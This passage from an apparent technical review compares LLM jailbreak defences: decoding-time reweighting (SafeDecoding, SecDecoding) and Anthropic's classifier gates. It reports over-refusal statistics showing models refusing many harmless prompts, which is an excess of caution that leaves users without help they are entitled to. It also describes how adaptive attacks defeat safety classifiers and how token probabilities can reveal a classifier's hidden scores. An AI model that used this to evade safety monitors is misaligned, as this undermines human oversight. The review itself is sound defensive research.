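Banerjee and colleagues also measured how often models refuse harmless prompts. On XSTest, Llama 2 refused 17.8% of them alone, 20.1% with SafeInfer and 80.3% with SafeDecoding. Howard and colleagues found a rate of about 44% for SafeDecoding on Llama 3.1, so the rate depends heavily on the generator and settings. The original tests of SafeDecoding and SecDecoding used general benchmarks instead of harmless prompts that look dangerous. SecDecoding hardly changed scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it lowered accuracy from 52% to 43% for Llama 3 8B and from 66% to 54% for the 70B model, which is hard to reconcile with the SecDecoding paper's claim of minimal degradation.

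SafeDecoding increased generation time by only 3% to 7% because it stops adjusting probabilities after the first two tokens. But *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) points out that both SafeDecoding and SafeInfer generally require fine-tuning a second model about as large as the generator. SecDecoding uses much smaller helper models, but it ran at 68% of normal speed on Qwen2-72B and 32% on Llama 3 70B.

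Wang and colleagues recovered the lost speed with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. SecDecoding then ran at 151% and 100% of normal speed. The undefended models in this comparison didn't use speculative decoding, so the figures combine the defence's slowdown with a speedup that an undefended model could also have had. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) found that accepting drafted tokens more readily lowered ordinary benchmark scores only modestly but raised attack success disproportionately.

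### Attackers who know the defence

*AlcaTRAz* (2026) distinguishes attackers who don't know a defence exists, those who know it exists but not how it works, and those who know its exact rule and can optimise against it. The experiments on SafeDecoding, SafeInfer and SecDecoding used known jailbreak methods and included no attack tuned to the defence, so they measure protection only against the first group. Xu and colleagues expect new attacks on SafeDecoding and suggest randomly varying α and the number of protected tokens. This would make the defence less predictable, but an attacker could keep repeating a prompt until the settings happened to be weak.

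*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows that tests with fixed attacks can be misleading. It tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, using methods that included automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 participants. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that add instructions or markers to the prompt had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but an adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

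None of these 12 defences changes token probabilities, so the results apply to reweighting only indirectly. The closest parallel is a group of four classifiers that screen text for prompt injection. The search attack beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Reweighting also relies on a learned model to recognise danger, so adaptive attacks would probably have substantially higher success rates than the low ones seen with fixed jailbreaks, though how much higher is unknown.

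Another weakness of SafeDecoding and SecDecoding is that they act mainly at the start of a response, so they can't prevent harm that begins after they stop intervening. The 31 responses that refused and then complied suggest that harm can begin late even when nobody has designed an attack to cause it.

### A deployed gate under sustained attack

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented deployed alternative. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples written to match a set of rules (the constitution) about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation used one classifier for the prompt and another for the output alone. It increased compute by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could get past it with outputs that looked harmless without the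 prompt. Later versions classify the response together with the prompt.

The newest version is a two-stage output gate. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states as it writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange. The system then decides whether to refuse by adding 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's logit, which is a logarithmic pool of the two.

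The probe has to judge every token as it appears, but the training labels cover only whole exchanges. If the probe learned from copied labels, as FUDGE does, it would score a harmless opening at 0.5 whenever half the exchanges with that opening turned harmful. Cunningham and colleagues want a low harm score there, so they weight the loss at token t by

e^(z_t) / (the sum of e^z over all tokens)

where z_t is the probe's average logit for harm over the latest 16 tokens. The positions where the probe most suspects harm therefore dominate the loss.

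Suppose the average logits at three positions are −4, −4 and 3. If the exchange is harmful, nearly all the weight falls on the last position, where the probe is right, and the loss is 0.06. An unweighted average would give a loss of 2.7, and training would push the early scores up. If the exchange is harmless, weighting raises the loss from 1.0 to 3.0, which heavily penalizes a single false alarm. The probe therefore learns to keep its scores low until harm appears.

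Like other boundary detectors, the probe suits a gate but not a reweighting system. Cunningham and colleagues list feeding classifier signals into sampling as future work. Reweighting would probably require a probe trained with a different objective. Their experiments don't compare gating and reweighting under equally strong attacks.

Paid attackers tested four versions of the gate. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions about these weapons, with each answer scoring at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's answer.

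| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused | Computing overhead, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

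Participants attacked the protected systems directly and could revise their prompts, which makes this a much harder test than a fixed set of jailbreaks. They spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. No attack got that system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

The improvement over the first row is less certain than it appears from the rates. If the newest system were as vulnerable as the oldest, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The reduction in computation is much more certain. A skilled attacker may also be able to do more than the bounty hunters did. Experts outside the programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find attacks on the third system that worked across the target questions, which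 the paid participants had not found.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on ordinary production traffic, very little of which is about weapons. XSTest is deliberately hard, so the rate isn't comparable with SafeDecoding's results on it.

### Reading the generator's own states

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. To test whether a probe makes different mistakes from an external classifier, they set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and ran it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe nearly matched the external Haiku-based classifier, and combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two external classifiers. The probe's scores were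 less correlated with the external classifier's than the scores of two external classifiers were with each other. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

These attacks came from a fixed collection, so the result doesn't show whether the probe would keep its advantage against people trying to defeat it. The probe reads hidden states that depend partly on the attacker's prompt, so a prompt that changes the generator's behaviour could also make the probe's scores wrong.

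*Root Defence Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reranks the generator's top candidates using a linear classifier trained on the hidden states of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. A small network with one decoder layer predicts each candidate's hidden state, which avoids running the whole generator on every candidate. In the paper's measurements, the classifier gave refusals of harmful requests higher harm scores than compliant answers, so the system picks the candidate with the highest harm score. The classifier seems to detect whether the generator has recognised a dangerous request, rather than whether the candidate is safe. If so, an attack that prevents the generator from recognising the danger would also prevent the classifier from detecting it.

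Nasr and colleagues also achieved a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, a defence that fine-tunes a model using its internal states. Circuit Breakers trains the generator instead of monitoring it, so this result only suggests that attackers can manipulate internal states through the prompt. Both sets of evidence support pairing a probe with an external classifier and testing the pair against attackers who know about both.

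### What scores and probabilities give away

A service that shows only the finished text gives an attacker less information than one that also returns token probabilities. Under the power rule, the probabilities can even reveal the safety scores. Let p and q be a token's probability before and after reweighting, s its score and γ the strength. For any two tokens A and B,

(q_A / q_B) ÷ (p_A / p_B) = (s_A / s_B)^γ

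An attacker who can run the unmodified generator and see the reweighted probabilities can divide the reweighted probabilities by the original ones to recover the classifier's scores, up to a constant factor. Even without the unmodified generator, the attacker can use the reweighted probabilities to tell whether a change to the prompt has made compliance more likely while every sampled response is still a refusal. An attacker learns much less per attempt from a gate that returns only an answer or a refusal.

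Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack the detectors' confidence scores as well as their verdicts. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) reports that, in tests on models that read images, an attacker with feedback succeeded 5.4 times as often as the same attacker without it. Neither result isolates the effect of token probabilities. Withholding scores and probabilities is still a sensible precaution, but it won't stop a patient attacker, since the human participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition succeeded with limited information. Withholding probabilities also prevents outsiders from adding a defence such as SecDecoding, which Wang and colleagues could apply to GPT-3.5 only because its interface returned the five most likely tokens with their probabilities.

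### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair test would compare the same generator unprotected, with reweighting, with a gate, and with both. The classifiers are hard to match because a gate needs a score for the text so far, while reweighting needs a forecast, so using the same scores for both would handicap one of them. A reasonable compromise is a single network with two output layers, both trained on the same responses.

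The systems being compared should also fail equally often on harmless prompts, counting vague and broken answers as well as refusals. Otherwise, a stricter threshold can look like a better design. *Blind, Not Weak* concludes that one change made the classifier stricter rather than better. The change reduced attack success from 45% to 28% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 63.5% to 78.5%.

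Reweighting has to score many candidates at every token, so the gate should have the same computation budget, which it could spend on a larger classifier. Either every system should use speculative decoding or none should.

The same attackers should then try every system in random order, with the same amount of time, number of attempts and knowledge of how each defence works. Attackers can tell from a gate's refusal that they have been caught, but a steered answer may leave them unsure. The test should preserve this difference because it is part of how the designs work.

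People who don't know which system wrote a response should judge how much it would help an attacker, because some attacks also damage the model's abilities. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. The judges should also see any harmful text that a streaming gate releases before it stops the response.

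At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 5% rate takes about 430 independent attacks on each system. Rare vulnerabilities take far more. Detecting a halving of the rate for Anthropic's oldest system in the table would take about 2.5 million attacks per system. The hours until the first success would be a more practical measure.
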